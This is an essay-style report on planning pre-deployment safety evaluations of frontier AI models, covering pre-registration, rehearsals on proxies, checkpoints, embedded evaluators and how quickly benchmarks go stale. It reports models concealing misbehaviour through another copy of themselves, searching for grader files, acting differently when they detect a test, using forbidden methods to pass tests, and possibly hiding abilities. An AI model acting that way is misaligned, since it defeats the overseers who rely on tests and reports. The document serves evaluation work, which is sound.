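Critics often object that pre-registration directs attention to questions people already know how to ask. Søgaard and colleagues present the dispute as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic cites a study of a multilingual language model in which the researchers could hardly have predicted which patterns would be interesting. The defender replies that researchers can label such work exploratory, and can relabel a registered study if they depart from the plan.

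The objection is more serious for AI safety than for ordinary research. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators will probably overlook some threats and that a model's failure on a test can't prove that it lacks an ability. A team that spends all its testing time on registered tests will find only the dangers it expected.

Labelling results as registered or exploratory solves part of this problem. Thomas and colleagues treated Grok 4.20 as their registered test and labelled their results on five later models as exploratory. An evaluator can do the same, but it also has to reserve staff and days for exploration, or the registered tests will take up all the time.

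Registering the protocol before anyone tests the model or its checkpoints prevents researchers from exploring first and then registering only what they already know will work. That they could do this is another of the sceptic's arguments.

A sensible rule is to let exploratory findings raise a model's risk tier, but to require the registered tests before lowering it. A model that has broken out of a sandbox even once has shown that it can, so it would be too strict to treat that finding as only a suggestion until someone repeats it, as most sciences would.

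METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the rule is needed. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A time-horizon measurement would not have revealed these incidents, however carefully METR had registered it.

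## Rehearsing on older models and early checkpoints

Once the tests and protocol are ready, an evaluator can rehearse the whole assessment on a proxy for the new model. If a broken environment takes two days to fix during a rehearsal, the release schedule is unaffected, but the same delay would use up a tenth of a review window of 20 business days.

### A full rehearsal

Staff should start as if the new model had arrived that morning. They connect to the proxy model, try every task once to find the broken ones, then complete the number of runs the protocol requires. Graders mark the answers, experts check a sample, reviewers read transcripts, and someone drafts the report. The people who will make the release decision should read the draft, because they may ask for a figure that nobody collected.

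Someone also needs to log when each step starts and ends, and what held it up. These times replace the guesses in the schedule. If the runs took four days, including a day and a half waiting on the developer's rate limit, a higher limit in the access agreement will save time that another engineer can't.

The developer's previous model is usually the best one for practising how to connect the evaluation to a model, since the new model will probably use the same interface and call tools in a similar way. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters. Evaluators can run it on their own computers without sending secret questions to anyone else, and nobody can withdraw it later.

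Refusals can spoil a rehearsal on a commercial model. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its biology sets. At 90%, a set of 300 questions produces only 30 answers, too few to test a grader properly. The evaluator can ask for a helpful-only version of the old model or find an open-weight model that refuses less.

The rehearsal also gives the team a reference score for checking its evaluation setup when the new model arrives. Suppose the old model succeeded in 62% of 200 runs during the rehearsal, but in only 40% of 50 repeat runs on the first day of access. Chance would rarely cause such a large drop. Something in the environment has probably changed, and the team should find out what before trusting the new model's scores.

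### Faults that only a stronger model exposes

An old model will expose most simple faults, such as scoring code that crashes or a prompt with the wrong file path, but fewer of the faults that take more ability to reach. On AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", models before Claude Mythos Preview got no more than halfway on average, so the later steps had received little testing.

| Fault | Why an old model may miss it | Partial substitute |
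|---|---|---|
| A late step in a long task is broken | It never gets that far | Start it from a saved milestone, or replay a person's solution |
| The token or time limit is too low | It gives up first | Run a script that keeps working until the limit |
| The task has a shortcut | It doesn't notice the shortcut | Tell it to look for one, and have an engineer look too |
| The grader marks excellent answers wrongly | It doesn't write any | Have experts write some |
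| Clues reveal that this is a test | It doesn't notice or mention them | Ask it whether this is a test, and why |
| The tasks are too easy | It still fails some of them | Add tasks that look far too hard |

A rehearsal will probably also underestimate how long reviewers will spend reading. If the old model stops after 200 actions and the new one continues for 1,000, reviewers could have five times as much to read.

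### How far behind a public stand-in may be

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about four months. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. DeepSeek was describing its own product, so the true lag could be longer.

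The gap that matters to an evaluator is larger still, because the new model will probably be ahead of today's best. If the stand-in lags by *L* months, the rehearsal takes place *R* months before the new model's release, and time horizons double every *D* months, then

new model's time horizon ÷ stand-in's time horizon = 2^((*L* + *R*)/*D*)

If the lag is four months, the rehearsal happens three months ahead, and time horizons are assumed to double every four months, the new model's time horizon would be about 3.4 times the stand-in's. If the stand-in's were two hours, the new model's would be nearly seven, or about nine and a half with a lag of six months. A suite whose longest tasks take four hours would look hard in the rehearsal but turn out fairly easy in the review window.

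### The checkpoints evaluators receive

An early checkpoint of the new model should be much more similar to the final version than any public model is. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on proxy models that are available earlier and are similar enough to the model the developer will deploy. It said that how to define "similar enough" and how to validate such results are open scientific questions.

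Outside evaluators already do some of their work on checkpoints. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies, that evaluators of o3 received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. For GPT-5, some evaluators also received versions with fewer safeguards or could read the model's reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

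For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect statements from system cards (the safety reports developers publish with their models) and evaluators' reports, then spot-checked the results. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5, and AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and a second one two days later.

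These statements give dates but don't describe what the developer changed before release. miclchen warns that the differences could be meaningful. By contrast, METR said it had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes its results much easier to apply to the released model. An evaluator who gets an earlier checkpoint should ask for a list of later changes and include it in the report.

Checkpoint results may also be harder to publish. The sample contract terms that OpenAI released define confidential information to include the outputs of any version or snapshot not yet public. Under that wording, results from an early checkpoint seem to stay confidential after the final model comes out, unless OpenAI approves their publication. An evaluator can ask for an exception before testing starts.

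### How later changes undo a result

Further training can add abilities, as may have happened between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Safety training can lower scores by teaching the model to refuse, and new tools can raise them.

Tests of what a model tends to do are especially fragile. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for files with names such as "grader.py" during tests. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers increased it. If later training makes a model better at recognising tests, the model may therefore behave better in them without being safer.

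Developers also change training in response to what they see. If a model starts cheating, they can fix the scoring that rewarded the cheating and restart from an earlier point, or add examples meant to overwrite the behaviour. Apollo Research worries that repeated patching could teach a model to look better without improving. It proposes that developers log what they saw and what they changed, then share the log with outside reviewers. Evaluators could also use the log to choose which tests to repeat.

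### What to rerun on the final version

Evaluators should always run attacks on safeguards and tests of the model's tendencies on the final version, along with any capability test on which the checkpoint scored close to the threshold. If the final version has new tools, fine-tuning for a particular field or the ability to handle longer texts, they should also repeat in full the tasks these changes could help with. Such changes are among AISI's reasons for testing a deployed model again.

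For other capability tests, a sample may be enough. Suppose the evaluator picks 200 questions at random from a set of 1,000 and gives them to both versions. If *b* is the number that only the checkpoint answers correctly, *c* the number that only the final model answers correctly and *n* the size of the sample, then

change = (*c* − *b*) ÷ *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²/*n*) ÷ *n*

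With *b* = 8 and *c* = 14, the final model scores 3 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from about −1.6 to 7.6 points. The evaluator can keep the checkpoint's result on the whole set if it was 15 points below the threshold, but has to run the full set again if it was 5 points below. This is a workable definition of "similar enough" for one question set, but it doesn't show whether the two versions are equally likely to deceive their users.

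A high score on a checkpoint needs less confirmation than a low one. The evaluator should normally assume that the final model can still do what the checkpoint did, since safety training may only have taught it to refuse.

From its evaluation of GPT-5, METR concluded that small further improvements to similar models were unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves out of human control. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes that evaluation as a step towards assessing near-future models as well as new ones.

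When OpenAI developed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could therefore ask only whether the model was a small improvement of that kind. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and found no changes to the model's architecture, training incentives or means of acting that would alter the risk. So METR had completed part of the assessment before the model existed. The method won't work for a large jump in ability, and it relies on the developer to disclose what changed.

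### Danger before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that thieves could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, or the model itself could sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. Thieves can steal a model for as long as the developer keeps it, even if the developer has stopped using it.

METR still considers testing before release necessary but not sufficient. It wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous ones before many employees start using the model. If those employees get the model eight weeks before the public does, the tests must be ready eight weeks before the public release.

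Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by questioning the model.

Evaluators can also test on fixed dates instead of waiting for a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and the assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. Fixed dates make staffing easier to plan, but a model finished a week after the window closes may have to wait for the next round.

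### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this as a commitment to give evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and already ran a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding firms that do other significant business with the developer.

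METR's arrangement is stronger. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

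METR was then the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. SecureBio was at the lowest level, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations:

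- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour.
- Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- Transluce, a research group, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
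- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

This access is useful but more limited than an employee's. Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised and that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

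Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### Would embedding shorten the window?

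If an embedded evaluator's access begins with an early checkpoint, the review window gets longer, perhaps by months, but embedding could shorten the wait between the final version and the decision.

In the earlier example, a team needs 20 working days. An embedded team that has already tuned its scaffold on checkpoints might need 1 day for set-up, 2 for repeat runs and 2 for transcript review, which would cut this work from 14 days to 5. But the attacks on safeguards, which run in parallel, still take 10 days, and reporting and the decision take another 6, so the wait falls only to 16 days. If the company also shares its classifiers early enough for the team to do 6 days of attacks beforehand, the wait falls to 11 days.

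Neither company set up its programme mainly to save this time. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the reported terms requires either company to wait for the evaluators before a release. Outside tests for biological dangers still mostly depend on narrower access, such as SecureBio's at Anthropic.

Detailed reviews can also take much longer than a review window. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. That pace is fine for questions about training and monitoring, but a developer planning to release a model in four weeks would have to start the review well before the model was finished.

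## How quickly prepared tests go stale

If an evaluator finishes a test nine months early, models have nine more months to improve before anyone uses it. A test is stale once its result can no longer affect the decision it was meant to inform, which can happen well before models score 100%.

How quickly a prepared test goes stale depends largely on what the evaluator wants it to show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model, distinguishes "rule-out" tests from "rule-in" tests. A low score on a rule-out test shows that a model lacks an ability, while a high score means only that the test can no longer exclude it. Rule-in tests are harder to pass, and passing one is evidence of danger.

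One test can be used for a while both to rule out a danger and to detect signs of it. In a set of tasks about acquiring and making a virus, Anthropic treats a score below 50% as ruling out the danger, a score above 80% as a sign of it, and anything in between as a reason for more testing. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the influenza version and 90% on the SARS coronavirus version, so neither version could rule out the danger any longer.

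### Why tests stop working

The most familiar reason tests go stale is saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score anyone expects. If the scores are close together but low, it calls this stagnation, and better models may make the test useful again. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, began this way. The best model scored 0.5% at the test's launch, so the test could hardly distinguish between models.

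Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly scores bunch by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the random error in that gap:

index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error of the gap)²)

An index near 1 means chance could easily explain the gap. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high or very high.

Akhtar and colleagues' finding that nearly half of the benchmarks they studied are saturated depends heavily on how they estimate the error. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. For example, Anthropic's system card lists five models that scored between 76.2% and 80.9% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Akhtar and colleagues' method gives those scores a saturation index of 0.86, which is high, while the ordinary standard error gives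 0.04, which is low. When they tried the ordinary method on their own data, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same category, but the ranking of benchmarks barely changed. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the share of benchmarks they count as saturated.

Contamination produces very high scores, but the model does worse on new questions of the same kind. Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and Anthropic suspects that contamination inflated the result. The competition took place in February 2025, and the model's training data includes public web pages up to May of that year, so it may include the questions. The 2026 edition would be a fairer test.

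A model with web access can also look up answers during the test. When Anthropic runs Humanity's Last Exam, it blocks a list of sites, including those that host the questions or articles about them. Someone has to keep adding to such a list as the answers spread.

Evaluation awareness can make a test misleading without any suspicious change in the score. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Opus 4.6, the model mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when AISI asked the models which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 was right 72% of the time. An evaluator who only counted mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

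It is more informative to change what the model believes and see whether it behaves differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with OpenAI's o3. Removing thoughts about being tested from the model's reasoning raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

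Evaluators can do this only if the developer lets them edit the model's reasoning. Apollo also wants access to the model's internal activity and to any tool the developer uses to suppress evaluation awareness. Apollo would benefit from this access, but Anthropic's results support the request. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words.

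Models may also learn to score well without doing the task. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to make low-level code run faster. Opus 4.6 consistently used forbidden methods in two parts of this test, a problem Anthropic had already reported for Opus 4.5. Anthropic also left out the airline section of τ²-bench, a customer-service test, because the maintainers hadn't yet fixed loopholes Anthropic had reported. Evaluators can check for this kind of staleness by closing the loophole and seeing whether the score falls.

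Finally, a test can go stale because the tools or the threat have changed. In the speed test, Opus 4.6 made code run up to 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold and up to 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with about eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours, so changing only the scaffold raised the model's result from roughly a day of expert work to more than a working week.

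Changes outside the model can also make a test result outdated. SecureBio's test of DNA screening measures whether a model can design fragments that get past the checks run by companies that make DNA to order. If those companies improve their checks, a model's earlier pass no longer shows that its designs would get through. An earlier failure also becomes less reassuring if attackers find a supplier that doesn't check.

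### How long recent tests lasted

Models took 14 months to saturate Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest problems. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The later score is for a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch AI had corrected or removed only 38% of the originals, so the corrections can't explain the whole rise.

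Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The foundation obtained the later score with its standard software. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing long tasks, so scores can still rise substantially only if evaluators keep using the standard software.

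Cybench contains 40 hacking challenges from four competitions. Anthropic ran 37 of them and skipped the other three because of infrastructure problems and lack of time. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 93% of attempts and solved every challenge at least once in 30 tries.

| Test | Launch | Later result | Time to that result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite | January 2026 | Best model at the 16-hour ceiling, March 2026 | 2 months | Too few long tasks to measure the best models |
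| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | Under 6 months | Useful with standard software, nearly used up with OpenAI's features |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months | Saturated |
| Cybench | August 2024 | 93%, February 2026 | 18 months | Saturated |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI stopped recommending it, February 2026 | 18 months | Contaminated, with many faulty scoring tests |
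| Virology Capabilities Test | April 2025 | 48.3%, February 2026 | 10 months | Above the expert average since launch |

Anthropic's threshold on the virology test is the virologists' average score, and o3 had already scored nearly twice that in SecureBio's original study. The test could therefore never show that the best models were below expert level, although it can still measure improvement because scores remain well below the maximum.

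These cases are mostly tests that became well known for going stale quickly, so they don't show that lifetimes are getting shorter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that benchmarks degrade faster than people can replace them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) instead treats the question as open until someone defines usefulness in advance and applies that definition to dated scores with error estimates.

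Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. The figure for young benchmarks is more useful to an evaluator, because it means that a test can easily become saturated within two years.

### Calculating a shelf life

For agent tasks, an evaluator can make a rough forecast from three numbers: the time *D* in which models' time horizons double, the longest task length *L* that the suite can measure well, and the best model's present time horizon *h*. Then

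shelf life = *D* × log₂(*L* ÷ *h*)

The logarithm counts how many doublings remain before the time horizon reaches the ceiling.

In METR's January 2026 figures, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. METR considers measurements above 16 hours (960 minutes) unreliable with its current tasks. That limit is three times Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, or 1.6 doublings away. At METR's estimated 89 days per doubling, models would reach it in about 141 days.

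Claude Mythos Preview reached the ceiling in March 2026, about four months after Opus 4.5 came out. That is close to the forecast, but it is only one case. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, so the model may have passed the ceiling by a wide margin.

The forecast is also sensitive to its inputs. In March, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The uncertainty in Opus 4.5's time horizon matters more, because the upper end of its interval was 2.3 times the central estimate.

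| Assumption for Opus 4.5 | Time to the 16-hour ceiling |
|---|---|
| 320 minutes, doubling every 89 days | 4.6 months |
| 20% lower, doubling every 89 days | 5.6 months |
| 320 minutes, doubling every four months | 6.3 months |
| Upper end of the interval, doubling every 89 days | 1.1 months |

The last row matters for release decisions. If a developer's threshold is 16 hours and its protocol requires the whole interval to be below it, the developer could use METR's suite to clear new models for only about five weeks after Opus 4.5. The suite could still be used to estimate new models' time horizons for longer than that.

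The length of the longest task is usually the wrong value for *L*. METR's suite includes tasks of up to 30 hours, and setting *L* to 30 hours would have given a shelf life of more than seven months. But the suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, which is too few for a reliable estimate at that length.

Question sets have no time horizon, so evaluators have to track how fast the error rate falls. On Cybench, the share of failed attempts fell from 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 21% for Opus 4.5 and 7% for Opus 4.6, within a little over four months. On the virology test, the same three models got 60%, 52% and 52% wrong, though some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. The pace on one test is therefore a poor guide to the pace on another.

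### How hard to make a new test

A builder can turn the formula around. If a suite takes *B* months to build and should stay useful for another *U* months, then

longest task needed = present time horizon × 2^((*B* + *U*)/*D*)

If a suite takes nine months to build and will be used for six, and the length of tasks the best models can do doubles every four months, the suite needs tasks about 13 times (2^3.75) as long as the ones they can do today. A test aimed only slightly above today's models will already be too easy when it is finished.

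| Doubling time | Nine months to build, six to use | Three months to build, six to use |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 35 times longer | 8.4 times longer |
| Four months | 13 times longer | 4.8 times longer |
| Seven months | 4.4 times longer | 2.4 times longer |

Most recent estimates of the doubling time are between three and four months. The seven-month figure comes from METR's older trend, which goes back to 2019. A builder who relied on it would make the tasks much too short.

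If the time horizon starts at 16 hours, a suite with 13 times the headroom needs tasks that take people about 215 hours, or more than five weeks of full-time work. If 30% of attempts succeed and the evaluator wants times from three successful attempts, measuring how long people take requires about 2,150 hours of skilled work per task, which costs $215,000 at $100 an hour. Evaluators will probably have to rely on expert estimates for most tasks of this length.

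Building a suite faster therefore saves staff time and also allows its longest task to be shorter. With a doubling time of four months, cutting construction from nine months to three reduces that task from 215 hours to 76. But a rushed suite is likely to contain more broken tasks.

In its call for evaluation projects, Open Philanthropy asked for tasks that would challenge world-class experts for days or longer. That was reasonable in early 2025, but tasks that take experts only a few days now leave very little headroom. Builders can also make tasks harder without making them longer, for instance by adding defenders to a hacking exercise, although they can't use the formula to estimate how much longer this keeps a test useful.

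### When the tests ran out for Claude Opus 4.6

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of the company's automated tests of autonomy had saturated. The tests were supposed to show that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, a capability that requires extra safeguards under the company's policy.

Anthropic's main suite had six research and engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 passed the thresholds on four and fell short on the harder versions of the other two, time series forecasting and writing a compiler. In one task, it sped up the training of a small language model 34-fold, where the threshold was fourfold. On a second suite of research tasks, it scored 0.612 against a threshold of 0.6, which Opus 4.5 had already narrowly passed.

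The model still scored below the threshold on one test, solving an average of 21.2 of the 45 hardest tasks from SWE-bench Verified, just under half. But this result was only weakly reassuring, because flawed scoring tests may have rejected some correct solutions.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey instead, asking 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolds and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given positive answers. It reports that all five had either been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, so none of the 16 still gave a positive answer.

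The follow-up may have cleared up misunderstandings, since some of the five had given inconsistent answers elsewhere in the survey. But Anthropic hadn't decided beforehand how many positive answers would change its conclusion, and it reports contacting only people whose answers pointed towards danger. Mowshowitz also objected, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the survey asked whether replacement was more than 50% likely, when someone who puts the chance at 10% hasn't ruled it out. He still thought Anthropic was right to release the model and that several of the test results remained meaningful.

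The biology tests had a similar problem. Anthropic's automated tests for its higher risk level were largely saturated, so it depended on uplift trials and expert red-teaming. Because these take longer, Anthropic ran them on an earlier checkpoint. It used scores on its automated tests to argue that the checkpoint and the released model had similar abilities. Stale tests can therefore lengthen an assessment, because evaluators have to replace fast automated tests with slower work involving people.

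Anthropic also changed a threshold in a trial where biologists wrote a protocol for making a difficult virus. It had registered that an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 would be an important warning sign, but lowered the figure to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts. Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, which is above both thresholds. If they had averaged three, the result would have been a warning sign only under the original threshold.

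Apollo received its first checkpoint on 24 January, less than two weeks before the release. Early testing found no serious misalignment, but the model often said that it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment and said that its testing was not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

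Apollo had tests it could run, but it doubted that they still measured what they were meant to. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new methods or adapt old ones. A working alternative would have had to exist before 24 January.

In place of a clear capability result, Anthropic prepared a second argument in its *Sabotage Risk Report*, published a few days after the model. The report argues that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions. Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, tests for hidden goals, and monitoring. It also cites the model's limits, including its unreliability on complex tasks and its limited ability to hide its reasoning or carry out complex long-term plans. Anthropic puts the risk at "very low but not negligible".

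This argument doesn't require a score below a fixed threshold, but it still needs evidence that the model's abilities are limited. Anthropic considers serious sabotage at least plausible from models with roughly the abilities of its own research scientists. The argument also relies more on tests of the model's goals, which evaluation awareness can undermine. Anthropic says it can't reuse the argument for every future model. Part of it depends on Opus 4.6 being similar to Opus 4.5, which had shown no obvious signs of hidden goals in widespread use.

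### What a saturated test can still do

A saturated test is still useful for checking the evaluation set-up, since a stronger model should score at least as well as its predecessor. If it scores much worse, the set-up may be faulty, or the model may be refusing or deliberately underperforming. Mowshowitz suggests comparing scores on dangerous tasks with scores on related harmless ones, because a model hiding an ability would have to keep its scores consistent across both.

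Saturated tests can also show how well safeguards work. If a helpful-only version answers 95% of a set of dangerous questions and the released version answers 5%, the safeguards are blocking most of the answers the model could otherwise give. Easy questions work well here because a wrong answer is unlikely to reflect a lack of ability. The same test may still distinguish between smaller or older models, including open-weight ones that anyone can modify.

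Transcripts may reveal differences that scores no longer show. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on questions and tasks it considered saturated because the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved them. AI judges compared pairs of correct solutions to these easy items, and the researchers used the comparisons to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder items in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

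The method's average squared error was 5.3 times lower than that of a simple baseline, which assumed that each new model was as capable as the average model of the previous half-year. That baseline is easy to beat while models keep improving, so the method's advantage would probably be smaller against a forecast that allowed for progress. Three other ways of using the transcripts, such as measuring their length and style, didn't significantly improve on the baseline.

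The method also needs the model's reasoning. Hiding it raised the error by a factor of about three to four in coding, cybersecurity and science. Developers of closed models don't consistently provide reasoning, so an evaluator would have to ask for it in the access agreement.

More seriously, judges that had seen only models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. A release review is partly meant to catch that kind of jump. Evaluators could reasonably test more if the transcripts are surprisingly strong, but they shouldn't rule out danger because the transcripts are weak.

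Saturation is sometimes good news. If a test is valid and models that score near its ceiling can do the real task reliably, evaluators have learned what they built the test to find out. For a safety test, they may have learned that the developer needs stronger safeguards, and creating a harder test would only delay those safeguards.

### Retiring and replacing tests

Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding when to revise or retire a benchmark while designing it. For a safety test, it makes sense to set a separate end date for each use. An evaluator might stop using a test to rule out an ability once the upper end of the best model's interval crosses the threshold. The evaluator could keep using the test to confirm that a model has the ability until scores approach the ceiling, and then use it only to check equipment and safeguards.

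If a test suite takes nine months to build and stays useful for six, work on its successor must begin three months before the first suite is ready. The evaluator would then have one suite in use and an average of one and a half under construction. The schedule should change when a new model does unexpectedly well, because a single release can shorten a suite's useful life by several months.

Evaluators often hold some finished questions or tasks in reserve and bring them in when the current ones leak. This protects against contamination but not saturation, since a model strong enough to saturate the current tasks will also saturate a reserve that is no harder. Most of FrontierMath was private, but models still solved nearly all of Tier 4 within 14 months. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference between public and private benchmarks, though only four in their sample were private. A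 useful reserve therefore includes tasks much harder than the ones in use.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that many people can write and check easy questions, but hard ones need authors who work near the limit of human ability and can judge what models will still find difficult. An evaluator can't quickly hire many such people when scores jump. It would do better to keep a smaller group under contract and commission hard tasks throughout the year.

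About every seven weeks, a new model has taken the lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. At that rate, if a test suite takes nine months to build, five or six new leaders would appear in that time. The evaluator can't rebuild the suite for each one, but can run each new leader on the existing suite and update the suite's expected retirement date.

Grants are better suited to building a test than to maintaining it. Open Philanthropy's earlier programme helped pay for benchmarks, including Cybench, that British and American government evaluators used to test new models before release. But its later grants lasted only six months to two years. If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years, so a test whose difficulty is set at the start of a two-year grant will almost certainly be out of date by the end.

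Replacing stale suites could be expensive. If a suite costs $1 million and lasts six months, keeping one working suite in each of four risk areas costs $8 million a year. That is most of the American center's $10 million budget, and it doesn't include the cost of testing models. The $1 million price is hypothetical, but it is within the range that Open Philanthropy offered for a single project.

Developers already share some of the expense. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distributes the virology test to several major companies, so each doesn't have to build its own. But a loophole or leak in a shared test affects every company's results at once. If the developers also pay for the replacements, they have some influence over how hard the next test will be.

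*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes lasting, independent institutions that continually renew their tests. These would suit the work better than one-off grants, because a public body with a multi-year budget could keep expert test writers under contract and start on replacements before the old tests go stale. It could also charge developers a fixed fee for each assessment, as long as developers had no say over the tests those fees funded.

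## The work that waits for the model, and how short the window can be

An evaluator with fresh tests, a registered protocol and a rehearsed team still has no results for the new model on the day access begins. The table lists the remaining work and shows whether extra people or computing power would shorten it.

| Task | More staff | More computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Several people can try different approaches at once | Helps if trials are queuing |
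| Scored runs | Little effect | Helps until all runs can go at the same time |
| Reading transcripts | Helps | Helps, through AI monitors |
| Repairing tests | Helps if they know the task | Little effect |
| Attacks on safeguards | Shortens each round of attacks | Speeds up automated attacks |
| Uplift trials | Allows more participants, who still need as long | No effect |
| Interpretation and decision | Little effect | No effect |

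### Elicitation

An evaluator can always try one more prompt or scaffold, so it needs some sign that further effort would change little. One such sign is a success rate that levels off as the model uses more tokens. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, so a larger budget would probably have made little difference.

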